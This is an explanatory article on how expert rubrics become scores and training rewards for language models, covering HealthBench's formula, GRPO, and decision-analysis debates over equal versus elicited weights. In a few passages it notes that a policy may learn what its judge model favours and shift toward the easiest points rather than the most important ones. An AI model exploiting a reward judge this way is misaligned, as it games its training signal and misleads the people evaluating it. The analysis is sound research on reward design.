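# Building trustworthy rubric-based rewards from expert judgments

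## How expert rubrics become scores and rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, each usually worth a number of points. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and developers of large language models adopted them because many of the questions people ask these models have no answer key. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but it takes a doctor to judge whether a reply about chest pain is good. A rubric puts the doctor's standards in writing so that a machine can apply them to thousands of answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the method from educational measurement to the testing of language models and then to their training.

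An expert writes criteria and assigns each a number of points, called its weight. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the model's answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts and weights into one number. This number is the model's score in a test and its reward in training, where an algorithm adjusts the model (called the policy during training) towards answers that score higher than its other answers to the same prompt. The weights are mostly small whole numbers that someone chose, and the debate over rubric rewards is largely about how much to trust these weights.

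### Criteria and verdicts in HealthBench

HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, is the standard example of an expert-written rubric set. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 medical conversations. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese clinical benchmark. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports that each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, excluding zero. Positive points reward something an answer should do, and negative points penalise a fault.

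A criterion's effective weight, its actual influence on the score, can differ from the number an expert assigned it. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) print a rubric from the benchmark's hard subset. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient's joint bleed will not stop and that the blood pressure is dropping. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The answer they graded mentioned fluids but neither the call nor the dose, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25. Leaving out the call lowered the score by 20 points, 10 not earned and 10 deducted, although no single criterion in the rubric is worth more than 10.

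The number of criteria has the same effect on a larger scale. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the benchmark's page in an open-source collection of model tests, lists 39% of the criteria under completeness, 33% under accuracy, 16% under context awareness, 8% under communication quality and 4% under instruction following. A topic with more criteria tends to have more points available, even though nobody set these shares as weights.

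The judge's instructions, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints, cover one criterion per call, so a rubric of 11 criteria takes 11 calls. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them. For a negative criterion, the judge has to report whether the fault is present, so it should mark a good answer "not met". A judge that marks "met" because the answer is good will wrongly deduct points.

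### The formula and its variants

HealthBench's rule for one conversation is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Only positive weights enter the denominator. A perfect answer scores 1, and a bad enough answer falls below zero.

An invented rubric for a question about chest pain makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

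| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Urges emergency care | 10 |
| Names warning signs | 5 |
| Asks about medicines | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 |
| Recommends an unsafe dose | −5 |

Answer A urges emergency care and meets no other criterion, so it scores 10/20 = 0.50. Answer B names the warning signs, asks about medicines and uses plain language, but never tells the user to get help. It also scores 0.50, from (5 + 3 + 2)/20. Few doctors would call these answers equally good. B's three lesser merits offset the one omission that could kill the patient, an effect decision analysts call compensation.

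Other formulas give different scores. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for law and finance, proposes a normalised score that also counts negative criteria in the denominator. The formula subtracts the lowest possible total from both the numerator and the denominator. In the chest pain example, that total is −5, so every answer's numerator rises by 5 and the denominator grows from 20 to 25.

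| Answer | Points | HealthBench rule | PRBench normalised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C: answer A plus an unsafe dose | 5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| D: all four merits, no unsafe dose | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blank page | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

*PRBench* normalises scores because experts can word the same criterion as a penalty or a reward, such as "recommends an unsafe dose" at −5 or "avoids an unsafe dose" at +5. Under HealthBench's rule, switching to the positive wording raises answer A's score from 0.50 to 0.60, whereas under the normalised rule A scores 0.60 with either wording. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that a blank answer gets a fifth of the marks because it incurs no penalty.

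Smaller choices, such as where to clip scores, also affect the result. According to both *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* and Inspect Evals, HealthBench allows negative scores for single conversations and clips only the overall average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode instead clips the score of every answer. Two answers that score 0.75 and −0.25 average 0.25 under the benchmark's rule and 0.375 under theirs, so two papers that both report a "HealthBench score" may have calculated it differently.

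Some variants change how criteria are weighed against each other. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) normalises positive and negative points separately. The chest-pain rubric has only one negative criterion, so its negative ratio would jump from 0 to 1 if the unsafe dose appeared, whether the expert had set that fault at 5 points or at 1. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) replaces yes-or-no verdicts with graded scores and takes their weighted average, giving hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1. *ClinConsensus*, which has 30 criteria per case, departs furthest from simple addition by giving no credit to an answer that falls below a physician-calibrated threshold.

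### From a score to a training signal

Most studies of rubric training use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

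Suppose the policy has written answers A to D for the chest-pain question. Under HealthBench's rule, their rewards average 0.56, and their advantages are −0.23 for A, −0.23 for B, −1.15 for C and 1.61 for D. Training pushes A and B down by the same amount, so the policy never learns that one of them is safer. PRBench's normalised rule gives the same four advantages. *RuACT* (2026) shows algebraically that a denominator shared by all answers to a prompt cancels, because it rescales the reward differences and the standard deviation by the same factor. A constant added to every answer's reward also cancels. Dividing by 20 instead of 25 can therefore change a published score by ten percentage points without affecting training.

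If each answer's score is clipped at zero, a reply containing only the unsafe dose scores 0 instead of −0.25. A blank reply also scores 0, so training does not favor it over the dangerous one.

Under GRPO, a criterion also has no effect, whatever its weight, when every answer in the group meets it or none does, because it adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out. *RuACT* measured how often this happens while Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained on medical questions. Of 122,768 question-criterion pairs, every sampled answer passed in 35.69% and every one failed in 25.19%, so about six in ten contributed nothing at that moment. Once a policy always urges emergency care, the 10 points for doing so no longer separate its answers, and the 2 points for plain language may decide which answer scores highest.

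### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the format for training instead of testing. Each criterion in their rubrics has one of four importance labels, whose weights they set by hand: Essential 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 and Pitfall 0.9. They word pitfalls as things the answer avoids, so that all weights are positive.

The researchers compared two ways of combining criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted sum of the results divided by the total weight. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer with the whole rubric in view and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which is then rescaled to between 0 and 1. Implicit aggregation avoids the need to tune weights, but only explicit aggregation lets people see afterwards how much each criterion counted.

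Turning points into labels can itself change a ranking. If we label emergency care Essential, warning signs Important, the questions about medicines and the plain language Optional, and the unsafe dose a Pitfall, the weights total 3.2. Answer A gets 1.9/3.2 = 0.59 and answer B gets 2.2/3.2 = 0.69. The two answers tied on points, but B now wins by 0.10 even though it never mentions an ambulance. This happens because the labels narrow the gap between the merits. Emergency care was worth five times as much as plain language in points, but is worth only about 3.3 times as much in labels.

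The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with 16 sampled answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Gunjal and colleagues report that the implicit variant did best, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over training on a plain 1-to-10 rating without a rubric. Its lead over a judge with a reference answer but no rubric was small. Using the same four generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

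GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in the final evaluation, so part of that gain may come from the policy learning what this particular judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more reliable, because answers on that benchmark are either right or wrong.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested the effect of weights, training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with model-written rubrics and holding out 1,000 others. Training with the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%, as did training without the pitfalls. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The table gives no error margins, so the 1.6-point gain from dropping the labels may be noise. In this test, the weights did not visibly help, but using a broader set of criteria did.

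### Who the expert is

Physicians' time is expensive, and Chen and colleagues name cost as the main reason researchers turned to automatic rubric writing. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, GPT-4o wrote the training rubrics for medicine and o3-mini wrote those for science, both working from reference answers. On the 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, Gunjal and colleagues got 34.8% after training on human-written rubrics, 35.9% with model-written rubrics based on reference answers, and 32.0% with model-written rubrics produced without them. These results suggest that expert knowledge helps, and that experts can provide it through example answers as well as lists of criteria.

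The term "expert rubric" therefore covers rubrics made in several ways. A physician may have written every line, as in HealthBench, or corrected a model's draft, as with some of the training rubrics in *ClinAlign* (2026), which includes both revised and unrevised drafts. Or a model may have inferred what the expert cared about from a reference answer, which sometimes comes from a stronger model itself. When a model infers the rubric this way, no expert has weighed one criterion against another. The model guesses the importance labels, and the researchers choose the numbers behind them. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, the prompt used to generate rubrics specified 5 points for essential criteria and −1 or −2 for pitfalls, but in the training runs a pitfall counted for 0.9 of an essential criterion. The relative weight of a pitfall had at least doubled without any physician's input.

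### Where error enters, and four views of what to do

The criteria themselves can introduce error. Two example rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues each contain a pitfall worth −1 point. The medical pitfall, "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast, describes a fault, while the chemistry pitfall, which begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume", states a requirement that a good answer meets. A formula that deducts a point whenever the judge finds the statement true will score the medical answer correctly but take a point from a good chemistry answer. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) sorts such defects into nine failure modes.

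The *Guide* also notes that sound criteria can produce misleading scores if their weights are wrong. One of its measures is the largest share of the full score that an answer can keep after failing one criterion that an expert panel considers essential. If emergency care is the only essential criterion in the chest-pain rubric, that share is 1 − 10/25, or 60%.

Verdicts add their own error. When Inspect Evals reran HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GPT-4o scored 0.32, matching OpenAI's paper, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 instead of 0.16. The rerun also used new answers, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap. Even a single judge can give inconsistent verdicts. In *RAR²* (2026), a study of judge reliability, a judge graded the same answers repeatedly during training on HealthBench, and more than 40% of the learning signals came from criteria on which its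 verdicts were unstable.

The formula is the remaining source of error. It can score A and B equally, or B higher, even when every criterion is sensible and every verdict is correct.

Researchers and decision analysts still disagree about how to turn expert judgments into a reward. Some favor simple or equal weights because they think choosing the right criteria matters far more than how they are weighted, and that fine differences in points add noise and false precision. Others favor careful elicitation, arguing that criteria do differ in importance and that experts can state those differences well if asked how much a specific improvement is worth. A third group would fit the weights to observed preferences or outcomes and adjust them as the policy learns. A fourth group rejects adding up points because plain language should never make up for failing to call for an ambulance, and would instead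 handle the gravest criteria through vetoes, thresholds or a strict order of priority.

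## The case for simple or equal weights

The case for simple weights predates language models. Psychologists who studied how well people predict a student's grades or a patient's diagnosis found that experts know what to look for but are rather bad at combining what they find. If the same holds for rubrics, the valuable part of a physician's work is writing the criteria, and debating whether one deserves 7 points or 8 is mostly wasted effort.

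### Experts who choose well and add badly

Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compares three ways of predicting how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty ratings. A regression used each applicant's admissions test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity. With weights fitted on half of the students, its predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty ratings of the other half. Putting the three measures on a common scale and weighting them equally raised the correlation to 0.48.

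The committee's 0.19 is the shakiest of these numbers. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so only 23 of the 111 students entered that comparison, and a correlation of 0.19 among 23 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also admitted all of them, partly on the strength of those ratings, which tends to depress the correlation further. But the advantage of equal weights over fitted ones does not depend on the committee, and Dawes found it elsewhere too. His table, based on work with his colleague Corrigan, gives these correlations with the true outcome:

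| Outcome | Human raters | Models of the raters | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois raters | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon raters | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

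Equal weights beat the human raters in every row. They also beat regression for the grades and the faculty ratings, but not for the psychiatric diagnoses, where 861 patients were plenty of data for fitting weights to 11 test scores. The experimenters set each ellipse's value by multiplying pairs of its features and adding the products. No weighted sum of the features can reproduce that rule exactly, but a plain sum still had a correlation of 0.97 with the values.

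The models of the raters come from a technique called bootstrapping, which fits a linear model to an expert's own judgments and then uses the model in place of the expert. The model outperforms the expert in all five rows. The usual explanation is that experts have a sensible policy but apply it unevenly, whereas a model applies it the same way every time. For the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan fixed only the direction of each variable, so that good grades could never count against an applicant, and drew the sizes of the weights at random 10,000 times. On average, these did about as well as the weights inferred from the raters. This suggests that the models did well because they were consistent and had the direction of each variable right, and that the raters' sense of relative importance added little.

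Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) confirmed in a meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, that models of people's judgments predict outcomes better overall than the people themselves. They found no clear sign that this advantage depends on the person's expertise. The gains are modest. In most of the medical, business, educational and psychological tasks they list, the model's correlation with the outcome is between 0 and 0.1 higher than the person's, and in some it is lower.

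Dawes's most striking medical example is a study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. Doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. The coded features did predict survival when weighted by regression. This is good evidence for letting experts choose and code the criteria, but it does not support equal weights, because the successful weights came from the survival data. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the effect of bootstrapping in this study at −0.01, so it would not have helped the doctors either.

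A rubric scored by formula divides the labor much as Dawes recommends, with the judge assessing each criterion and the formula combining the results. *Rubrics as Rewards*, however, found that training worked best with implicit aggregation, in which the judge also does the combining. Language models may be better than admissions committees at combining evidence, or the hand-set weights in the competing formula may have been poor.

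### Why the exact weights matter so little

A short derivation explains most of these results. Take $k$ criteria, standardised so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose every pair has the same correlation $r$. An expert gives them weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ that sum to 1. The variance of the weighted total is

$$\sum_j w_j^2 + r\Big(1-\sum_j w_j^2\Big) = r + (1-r)\sum_j w_j^2$$

With equal weights, the sum of squares is $1/k$ and the variance is $r + (1-r)/k$. Every criterion has this same covariance, $r + (1-r)/k$, with the equal-weight total. Because the expert's weights sum to 1, the expert's total has it too. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the totals:

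$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{r + (1-r)/k}{r + (1-r)\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

The four merits in the chest-pain rubric are worth 10, 5, 3 and 2 points. Dividing each by their total of 20 gives weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, whose squares sum to 0.345. The table also includes the most unequal case, an expert who cares about only one of the four criteria.

| Correlation between criteria | Equal weights against 0.5, 0.25, 0.15, 0.1 | Equal weights against a single criterion |
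|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

When criteria are positively correlated, an answer that does well on one tends to do well on the others, so the choice of weights hardly affects the ranking. Rankings under different weights agree less when the criteria are unrelated. When the criteria are negatively correlated, two experts who agree on the full list of criteria but not on the weights can rank the answers quite differently.

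The right-hand column is a lower bound that Einhorn and Robin Hogarth published in 1975. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) gives it as a minimum squared correlation of $[1+(k-1)r]/k$. For 11 unrelated criteria ($k=11$, $r=0$), the median number in HealthBench, the correlation could be as low as 0.30.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that small errors in the weights lose little accuracy, because the loss for a standardised predictor is the square of the error. If the right coefficient is 0.9, anything from 0.8 to 1.0 loses at most 1% of the variance. He considered $k$ independent predictors whose true coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and claimed that replacing them all with 0.5 gives an expected loss below $k/96$ of the variance, or about 3% for three predictors. The true figure is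 twice that, about 6% for three predictors, which is still not large. An error spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25 has a mean square of 1/48, but Wainer's integral omits the division by the width of the interval. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, note that a 1978 paper by Laughlin had found errors in Wainer's loss estimates, but they still call his conclusions tenable and important.

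Fitted weights also need a lot of data. According to Dawes, regression weights need 15 to 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal weights on new cases. For a rubric of 11 criteria, that means 165 to 220 answers to a single prompt, each with an overall verdict good enough to fit the weights to. Nobody collects that many answers for each of 5,000 conversations. Pooling similar criteria across prompts would reduce the number, but we would have to assume that a criterion matters equally wherever it appears.

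Advocates of equal weights disagree about whether to keep them when data are plentiful. Wainer reports that Einhorn and Hogarth would give them up once a large sample shows statistically that the true weights differ. Wainer would usually keep them, since the loss is small even when the true weights are known. Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, concluded that equal weights are rarely appropriate in practice. In his simulations, ordinary regression and ridge regression, a variant that steadies the estimates when predictors overlap, both predicted better than equal weights except when the true coefficients were all positive and not too far apart and the sample was below about 50.

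Rubrics meet some of Newman's conditions. Experts can word every criterion so that meeting it is good, and graded answers to any one prompt are scarce. Rubrics are much less likely to meet the condition that the true weights are close together. *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, a forum post about these findings, suggests that equal weights work partly because experts pick variables of comparable importance. But HealthBench's physicians listed criteria about calling an ambulance alongside criteria about style.

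### Choosing the best option

In the most effective published criticism, McClelland accepts the mathematics but disputes where it applies. Dawes and Wainer were predicting outcomes for everyone in a group, whereas a decision-maker wants the single best option and can discard any option that another matches or beats on every attribute. Among the remaining options, any option that is better than another on one attribute must be worse on a different one, so the correlations between attributes turn negative even if they were positive in the full set.

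McClelland estimated that two attributes typically have a correlation between −0.7 and −1 among the remaining options. At a correlation of −0.93, equal weights would explain only 12.4% of the variance in the evaluations of someone whose true weights were 0.75 and 0.25. If the attributes were uncorrelated, equal weights would explain about 80% of the variance, because their scores would have a correlation of 0.89 with that person's evaluations.

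Dawes's own showcase example illustrates the difficulty. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the candidates on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. This worked very well as a way to settle the dispute. The city council accepted the resulting choice, which had more stopping power than the old bullet and was less likely to injure.

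McClelland went back to the same ratings, using stopping power and severity of injury, and found that only three of the 80 bullets could score highest under any weighted sum. The first scores highest if stopping power has a weight below 0.33, the second from 0.33 to 0.54, and the third above that. With equal weights, the second scores highest, but a person who put 0.7 on stopping power would get only 65% of the value of their best choice from it. So the weights did determine which of the three bullets the police got.

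Equal weights can still lead to the wrong choice even when their totals correlate highly with the buyer's. Stillwell and Edwards used random numbers to score eight imaginary cars on four attributes, and assumed a buyer who weighted the attributes 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. After they removed the plainly inferior cars, four remained, and the equal-weight totals for those four correlated 0.90 with the buyer's totals. But the car with the highest equal-weight total was not the buyer's best option, and choosing it meant a loss of 17.3% by the buyer's standards. McClelland reports a real case using the Automobile Club of Southern California's rating system, in which equal weighting led to a car worth 59 instead of one worth 68.

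Both papers still support much of the case for simplicity, because getting the weights in the right order was nearly enough. Weighting the Automobile Club's attributes by rank selected the same car as the official weights. Stillwell and Edwards also describe an unpublished simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options and five attributes, whose true weights were 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Among the 100 options that no other option dominated, totals from equal weights correlated 0.51 with the true totals. Totals from weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which have the right order but the wrong sizes, correlated 0.96. A rubric with three or four importance levels is close to this scheme, and the evidence supports it much better than strictly equal points.

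### Equal weights on rubrics

Fitted weights are least practical for long rubrics. For *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers wrote an average of 150 criteria for each of 100 tasks, such as building a financial model, and gave each criterion 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. By Dawes's rule, fitting 150 weights would take at least 2,250 graded attempts at a single task.

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) tested whether the choice of weights changes the results of a consulting benchmark. They had former consultants grade three AI research agents on 70 tasks. Half of each score came from yes-or-no checks and half from five criteria rated 0 to 3. OpenAI's o3 scored 61.4 points, Gemini 52.6 and Claude 38.5, although the paper prints this order backwards in a few places. Under four alternative weightings, the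 order stayed the same and each agent's average changed by less than 1.5 points.

This test was very unlikely to come out differently. The gaps between the agents are 9 and 14 points, and three of the four weightings only shift points between the checks and the five criteria, whose scores correlate at 0.80. The fourth changes the weights of the criteria only slightly, and the criteria correlate with each other at about 0.60. With those numbers, the formula above gives a correlation of over 0.99 between the old and new rubric totals. The benchmark's rule that an answer scores zero if any criterion gets a zero mattered far more. Removing it raises Claude's average by nearly 12 points.

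The benchmark also averages over many tasks and compares whole systems. A stronger system tends to score higher on most criteria, and equal weights depend on that correlation. GRPO compares answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt, so differences in general ability can't produce the correlation there.

The chest-pain rubric shows how equal weights can go wrong. With one point per criterion, answer A, which only urges emergency care, scores 0.25, while answer B, which meets all the other criteria, scores 0.75. Under the original points, they tied. If the policy had written all four answers from the earlier example, and the unsafe dose also carried a one-point penalty, the advantages of A and B would be −0.63 and 0.63, so training would make B more likely. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a milder example, in which an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct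 one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

Rank weights do not fix this. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give A 0.40 and B 0.60. The steeper weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which Stillwell and Edwards also tested, give A 0.48 and B 0.52. A wins only if emergency care outweighs the other three merits combined, and no ranking of the criteria can express that.

Equal points also differ from the equal weights that Dawes tested. Dawes standardised every variable first, and considered it nonsensical to add incomparable variables without doing so. Rubric scoring usually omits this step. A yes-or-no criterion that half the answers meet has a standard deviation 2.3 times as large as one that 95% of them meet, so with equal points the first has more than twice the influence on the ranking. Standardising would remove this difference, but it would also give the most influence per point to whatever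 is rarest, even if it is trivial.

A deeper problem is that a rubric weight often expresses how much something matters rather than predicting an outcome. Dawes's studies had an outcome, such as a grade or survival time, so the weights could be judged by how well the total score tracked it. But when a rubric assigns 10 points to urging emergency care, the weight states how serious it is to omit that advice, and no correlation can show that the right number was 5. Remus and Jenicke raised a version of this objection, arguing that correlations ignore differences in the seriousness of mistakes, such as calling a psychotic patient neurotic. Dawes replied that their argument had no force because they hadn't specified how serious any of the mistakes were. That was a fair reply in 1979, but it doesn't apply when a physician has specified the seriousness of an omission by deducting 10 points for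 it.

The case for equal weights is therefore strongest when the rubric is used to measure answers that already exist and has many criteria of similar importance. Dawes's applicants could not rewrite their transcripts to suit his formula, but a policy in training produces new answers in response to the reward, and it will shift toward whatever points are easiest to earn. If an answer has limited room, a paragraph that earns three easy points can displace a sentence that earns one hard point, and criteria whose scores rose together before training may start to trade off against each other.

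## The case for eliciting weights with care

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several respects, would object to the way most rubrics assign points. A rubric writer asks a physician how important it is, from 1 to 10, that an answer urges emergency care. That question has no proper answer according to multi-attribute value theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976. A weight is a rate of exchange between criteria, and it is meaningless until we know how far each criterion can vary.

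### Weights as rates of exchange

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, compares scores on different criteria to sums of money in different currencies, which nobody can add up without exchange rates. He considers the question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" ill-formed, unlike the question of how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for doing less well on another.

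A criterion's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it, as well as on how much people care about it. Suppose someone looking for a flat would pay £100 more a month for a balcony, and every extra pound of rent bothers them equally. If rents run from £900 to £1,000, the balcony is worth as much as the whole difference in rent, so the two criteria have equal weights. If rents run from £900 to £1,900, rent needs ten times the weight of the balcony, even though the person's preferences haven't changed. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of safety, which matters a great deal to a family buying a car but should have a low weight if all the cars are about equally safe.

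The rates are still needed when no one states them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One lists two travel options with their costs, the other recommends a single option in a few words, and each meets a different two of the four criteria. If the first answer's two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the other two have weights of 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

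Language models often pick a winner anyway. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact verdicts for 1,345 such conflicts, told them to declare conflicts undecided and forbade them to go by the majority of criteria. With reasoning switched off, the models chose a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. In all 577 cases where a model kept its choice when the answers' order was reversed, it had chosen the answer that won on more criteria. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, always followed the instruction to declare conflicts undecided when judging the answers' text. When given no trade-off rule, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of those it did not state the trade-off it had assumed. If nobody elicits the weights, a judge that gives an overall rating may therefore supply its own, and these may amount to little more than a count of criteria.

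### When adding up is legitimate

The standard model in value theory is a weighted sum. The value of an option $a$ is

$$v(a) = \sum_j w_j\, v_j(a)$$

where $v_j(a)$ runs from 0 at the worst level of criterion $j$ to 1 at the best, and the weights sum to 1. A rubric with yes-or-no verdicts is a special case in which $v_j$ takes only the values 0 and 1.

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, give two conditions for the sum to be valid. The first is mutual preferential independence, which means that a person's preferences over any subset of the criteria do not depend on the levels of the other criteria. The second is difference independence, which means that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same regardless of the levels of the others.

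Rubrics can easily break both conditions. Imagine three criteria: the answer says to call an ambulance, it says to go to the nearest emergency department, and it uses plain language. If an answer already says to call an ambulance, a physician may prefer that it use plain language rather than also mention the emergency department. If it doesn't, the physician will surely prefer that it mention the emergency department. The first preference requires a larger weight for plain language and the second requires a larger weight for the emergency department, so no set of weights fits both.

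Morton describes the same problem with a house-buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but cares little about having both. He replaces the two criteria with the broader aim behind them, facilities for exercise. The chest-pain rubric already does this with its single criterion for urging emergency care. Merging criteria doesn't work in every case. Plain language improves a safe answer but may make an unsafe dose easier to follow, and no broader criterion covers both plain language and safety. The model then needs a term for the combination, or a rule other than addition.

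### Six ways of asking

Most rubric writers use direct rating, in which the expert gives each criterion a number on a fixed scale. In SMART, the simple multi-attribute rating technique, the expert starts with the least important criterion and rates the others against it. If the least important gets 10 points, one that seems four times as important gets 40. Neither procedure includes the range of each criterion. In *SMARTS and SMARTER*, Edwards and Barron (1994) proposed two improvements. SMARTS adds ranges (the final S stands for swings), and SMARTER needs only a ranking.

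In swing weighting, the expert imagines an option at its worst level on every criterion and chooses which criterion to raise to its best level first. That improvement, or swing, gets a value of 100. The expert then ranks the remaining swings and says what each is worth relative to the first. In Morton's example, a house-buyer first chooses a price cut from £220,000 to £120,000. Moving from the outer zone to the centre comes next and is worth 85% as much as the price cut, while an increase from 500 to 700 square feet is worth 50% as much and giving the house some character is worth 30%.

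The trade-off procedure replaces these percentages with choices. Morton's buyer prefers a small flat at £120,000 to a large one at £220,000. The analyst raises the price of the small flat until the buyer is indifferent between the two, say at £180,000. On the buyer's scale for cost, £180,000 scores 50 out of 100, so the full swing in size is worth half the full swing in cost. In general, if $B$ is the criterion the analyst adjusts and $x$ is the level at which the expert becomes indifferent, the weight of criterion $k$ is $w_k = w_B\,v_B(x)$.

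An analyst can't adjust how fully a model meets a yes-or-no rubric criterion, but could adjust how often the model meets it. Suppose one model always names the warning signs but never urges emergency care, while another urges emergency care in some of its answers but never names the warning signs. If a physician finds them equally good when that share is 25%, naming the warning signs is worth a quarter as much as urging emergency care. This method suits a policy that will write thousands of answers, although it assumes that value rises in proportion to frequency. Morton also warns that many people find the related questions about gambles confusing.

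The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, breaks the task into pairs. For every two criteria, the expert says how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. These ratios fill a matrix $A$, where $a_{ij}$ is the importance of criterion $i$ relative to $j$ and $a_{ji}$ is its reciprocal. A consistent expert's ratios multiply, so that $a_{i\ell} = a_{ij}a_{j\ell}$, and one set of weights then reproduces them all. For other matrices, the analyst takes the weights from the principal eigenvector, the positive solution of $Aw = \lambda_{\max}w$, and calculates a consistency ratio:

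$$CR = \frac{\lambda_{\max}-K}{(K-1)\,RI_K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria, and $RI_K$ is the average of $(\lambda_{\max}-K)/(K-1)$ over random matrices of the same size. The ratio is zero when the expert's judgments are consistent, and analysts usually ask the expert to reconsider them if it exceeds 0.1.

A good consistency ratio doesn't guarantee that the weights match the expert's judgment. Suppose a physician considers emergency care 4 times as important as warning signs, and warning signs 5 times as important as plain language. Emergency care should then be 20 times as important as plain language, but the scale stops at 9. If the physician enters 9 for that comparison, the weights are 0.71, 0.23 and 0.06, so emergency care counts for only about 12 times as much as plain language. The consistency ratio is about 0.06, which still passes.

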